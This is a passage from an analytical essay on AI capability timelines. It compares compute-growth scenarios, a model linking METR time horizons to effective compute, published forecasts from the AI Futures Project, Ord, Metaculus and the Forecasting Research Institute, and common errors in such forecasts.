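| 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 4.9 years | 9.6 years |
| 10,000-fold | 3.4 years | 6.5 years | 12.8 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.1 years | 9.8 years | 19.2 years |

Flat spending roughly doubles the wait in every row, and slower algorithmic progress doubles it again. Together, they add less than five years to the wait for a hundredfold gain and 14 years for a millionfold gain.

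Spending hasn't gone flat yet, though. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year until the end of 2029, about when growth looks likely to slow, effective compute will have risen roughly 3,400-fold (15³). If a threshold needs a thousandfold gain, AI would then reach it in mid-2029, before the ceiling. If it needs a millionfold gain, AI would reach it between early 2034 and late 2037, long after the ceiling.

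Slower growth can reverse the first of those conclusions. In a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edelman discussed how much of the fivefold growth came from longer training runs, which developers have little reason to extend much beyond three to six months. Without that contribution, compute grows 2.5-fold to threefold a year. At 2.5-fold, effective compute rises only about 420-fold by the end of 2029, so it reaches the thousandfold threshold after the ceiling.

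Nobody knows how large a gain in effective compute either threshold requires. Sevilla and Edelman guessed what AI could do in 2030 if trained with 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times the compute of the largest runs when they spoke. They expected agents that handle simple computer tasks cheaply and consistently, and AI that writes most or all code, but disagreed about whether engineers would still review it. Both expected engineers to keep deciding what to build. Counting better algorithms, such a run would be a more than hundred-thousandfold gain in effective compute, yet the AI they described would not clearly replace a remote worker.

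### A model of what a slowdown would do

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon directly, so they did not need to estimate the unknown gain. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the ideas-production equation with experimental compute as the only research input. They also assumed that developers increase training and experimental compute at the same rate.

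Write *g* for the yearly growth rate of compute, in logarithms, and *R* for the return to research. Efficiency then settles at a growth rate of *R* × *g*, so effective compute grows at (1 + *R*) × *g*. If a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by η per cent, then

growth rate of time horizon = η × (1 + *R*) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. In this model, that could happen only if η stayed constant, which makes the time horizon a power law in effective compute. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

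If η is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family of models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. For Llama they ran METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and they also estimated time horizons from scores on other tests. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after they allowed each combination of family and test its own starting level.

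The line flattened for the largest models. One reason could be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's actual compute with the amount needed to reach the same loss in a run that balanced model size and text well, and the fit rose to 0.949. They don't call this result decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remained.

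The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80 per cent success, it would do so seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

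The delay also gets longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let η fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 0.972 and the delay in reaching 50 per cent success on one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

### How the model has held up

OpenAI's 2025 projections already look out of date, because the industry's spending has grown far faster than UBS forecast at the time. The date of the slowdown matters a great deal in this model, because a year of fivefold growth in compute lengthens time horizons as much as five years of flat spending. If spending flattens one year later, every milestone after that comes about four years sooner.

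The trend has also sped up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update estimates GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If task length had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5 in August 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in January 2028. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 months before that, in September 2026. At the new pace, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks in the spring of 2027, before any slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected.

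That date needs a wide margin of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the METR update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, the models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement.

Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain the change, at least at Anthropic, where METR ruled it out. If η were still 0.454, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, and compute were growing fivefold a year, a 3.6-month doubling time would require efficiency to grow about 32-fold a year, well above most estimates. It is more likely that η has risen, perhaps because reinforcement learning now trains models on this kind of long, checkable task. Growth in time horizons can evidently speed up without a matching speed-up in compute growth, so it might also slow by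 less than compute growth does.

The most important assumption is that research labour, human or artificial, never limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed it in an appendix, giving labour a weight of about two-thirds and letting OpenAI's staff grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they included only human staff, not AI that does research. Under their formula, if spending stayed flat, time horizons would grow at 20 per cent of the old rate with compute as the only input, 30 per cent if staff also kept growing 1.6-fold a year, and 46 per cent if AI instead tripled the supply of research labour every year.

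In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. If only experiments limited progress, the agents wouldn't be worth any compute. The question was hypothetical, and people may overstate how much they need a convenient tool, but an answer of 30 per cent is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the model, in which compute is the only input.

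Whitfill and colleagues are probably right that a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI, with the longest delays for the most demanding thresholds. Their dates for one-month tasks look several years too late. The model is most useful as a forecast of what happens if spending slows and AI helps little with research.

### What published forecasts assume

Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, but he doesn't name a threshold or a date for reaching one. His view depends on the poor returns to reinforcement learning. Early in 2026, he thought it had perhaps two more tenfold increases left. He suggested that scaling might then matter about half as much as before, though he allowed that someone could find a new method to scale.

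The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the opposite. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

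Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, doesn't require forecasters to use a common model. Its question on the first general AI system includes a physical task, assembling a model car, so the forecasts it collects aren't about remote work.

| Forecast | Threshold | Assumptions about compute and algorithms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | None stated | Cheap gains from reinforcement learning run out | Appreciable slowing from 2027 |
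| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | One-month software tasks, 50% success | Spending growth slows from about 2028 and slows algorithms too | 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | AI speeds up research, and nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical jobs | Left to each panellist | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
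| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including a physical task | Left to each forecaster | October 2032 |

The spending ceiling has little effect on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, because they expect AI to take over its own research before growth in compute slows. They therefore disagree with Ord mostly about whether AI can speed up research enough. Their August model also used revenue as one guide to progress. The leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly every year. They expect revenue growth to slow, with a central estimate of fivefold to sevenfold a year, which would still be faster than the 3.65-fold yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs.

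The group's simplest method shows how much such forecasts depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast. He thought the excess of this speed-up over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI would be able to replace a company's programmers when the speed-up reached 20-fold. The excess would take 21 months to rise from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up was 1.04-fold. Starting from an excess of 0.04, the rise would take 44 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2030.

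By November, Lifland and colleagues had put most weight on METR's study of Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

This conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.3-fold, the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt predicted for the year. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell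 which figure to prefer.

Other readers of the METR study moved in the same direction, but not as far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. She said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

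### Test results and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, is the most direct challenge to these early dates. Naam compares METR-style time horizons with data on what agents accomplish inside AI companies. He estimates that the real horizon at 80 per cent success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from models' test scores gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

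OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. Fitting METR's curve through each pair of points gives these time horizons:

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
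| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In seven months, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80 per cent values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder work. Still, the pattern supports Naam. It matters for multiplying labour because tenfold gains need very high reliability, which seems to be improving much more slowly than the ability to finish a long task occasionally.

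In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates a smaller gap, with time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. His estimate is for 50 per cent success, where the gap should be narrower. But if METR's latest figure is a working week, OpenAI's October data imply a gap of about 18-fold even at that success rate.

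He also finds that, on programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, time horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's. A forecast that is right for that kind of work can therefore be years too early for ordinary jobs.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record, and its forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then delayed the group's median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research.

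In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed little and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Three months later, the whole group expected the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

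Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. Either it was missing something important or METR's figure is too high. A forecast that assumes the model was missing something will move back if METR's figure turns out to be too high.

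Greenblatt's forecasts have also been both too high and too low. In August 2025 he wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. He then predicted less acceleration for 2026 than METR found.

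The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly underestimated the pace of progress on questions where early results are available. In April and May 2026, its experts' median forecast for the longest 80 per cent time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Naam's conversion from test scores implies a horizon of nearly nine hours for the best models in late 2026, although nobody has confirmed this by running the tasks.

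Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that, judging by recent test results, the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The panellists were forecasting professional-level work across nearly every office occupation, and they may have been too pessimistic about software tests but roughly right about the difficulty of everything else.

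Ord's forecast can't be tested until 2027. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show one. He also said that time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, so a fair test of his view has to hold the cost of each task constant.

### Errors that change the answer

Some forecasters count hardware progress twice. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute already includes better hardware. Multiplying by another 1.37 for hardware is an easy error to overlook at first, because it shortens the wait for a thousandfold gain only from 2.6 years to 2.3, but over ten years it overstates compute 23-fold. A reader can check for this by dividing the projected growth in compute by the improvement in hardware. If the result is higher than the growth in spending that the forecaster assumed, hardware has been counted twice.

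A forecast can also count AI's help with research twice, because recent rates of progress already include it. The AI Futures Project found this mistake in its own model in August. The model had treated the current pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI, then added AI's contribution, so it predicted progress that was too fast. A forecaster can check for this error by starting the model a year or two in the past and seeing whether it predicts more progress than occurred.

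Another mistake is to use catch-up rates of 16-fold or 60-fold a year for an ability that no model has yet reached. With flat spending and 16-fold efficiency growth, a thousandfold gain takes 2.2 years, compared with 2.6 years in the case with no slowdown. A forecast in which progress is faster with flat spending than with growing spending has probably confused catching up to existing abilities with reaching new ones.

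Changing the threshold midway is harder to spot. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He disclosed it and may well have been right, but a reader who sees only the new date will take it as evidence that AI is improving faster. Recalculating the new forecast with the old threshold separates the effect of the threshold change from that of faster progress. The same problem arises when people compare the group's dates for automated coding with its dates for a superhuman researcher.

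Agreement between methods can also create false confidence. In August, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and revenue. They gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and each method extrapolated the progress of the same few companies. Within three months, one report had persuaded the group to move its forecasts much earlier. It helps to check whether a single surprise would shift all the methods before treating them as separate evidence.

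People often repeat a forecast without its condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, so combining the two medians (0.5 × 0.8) gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies did, AI could miss those dates even though more training was still worth its cost.
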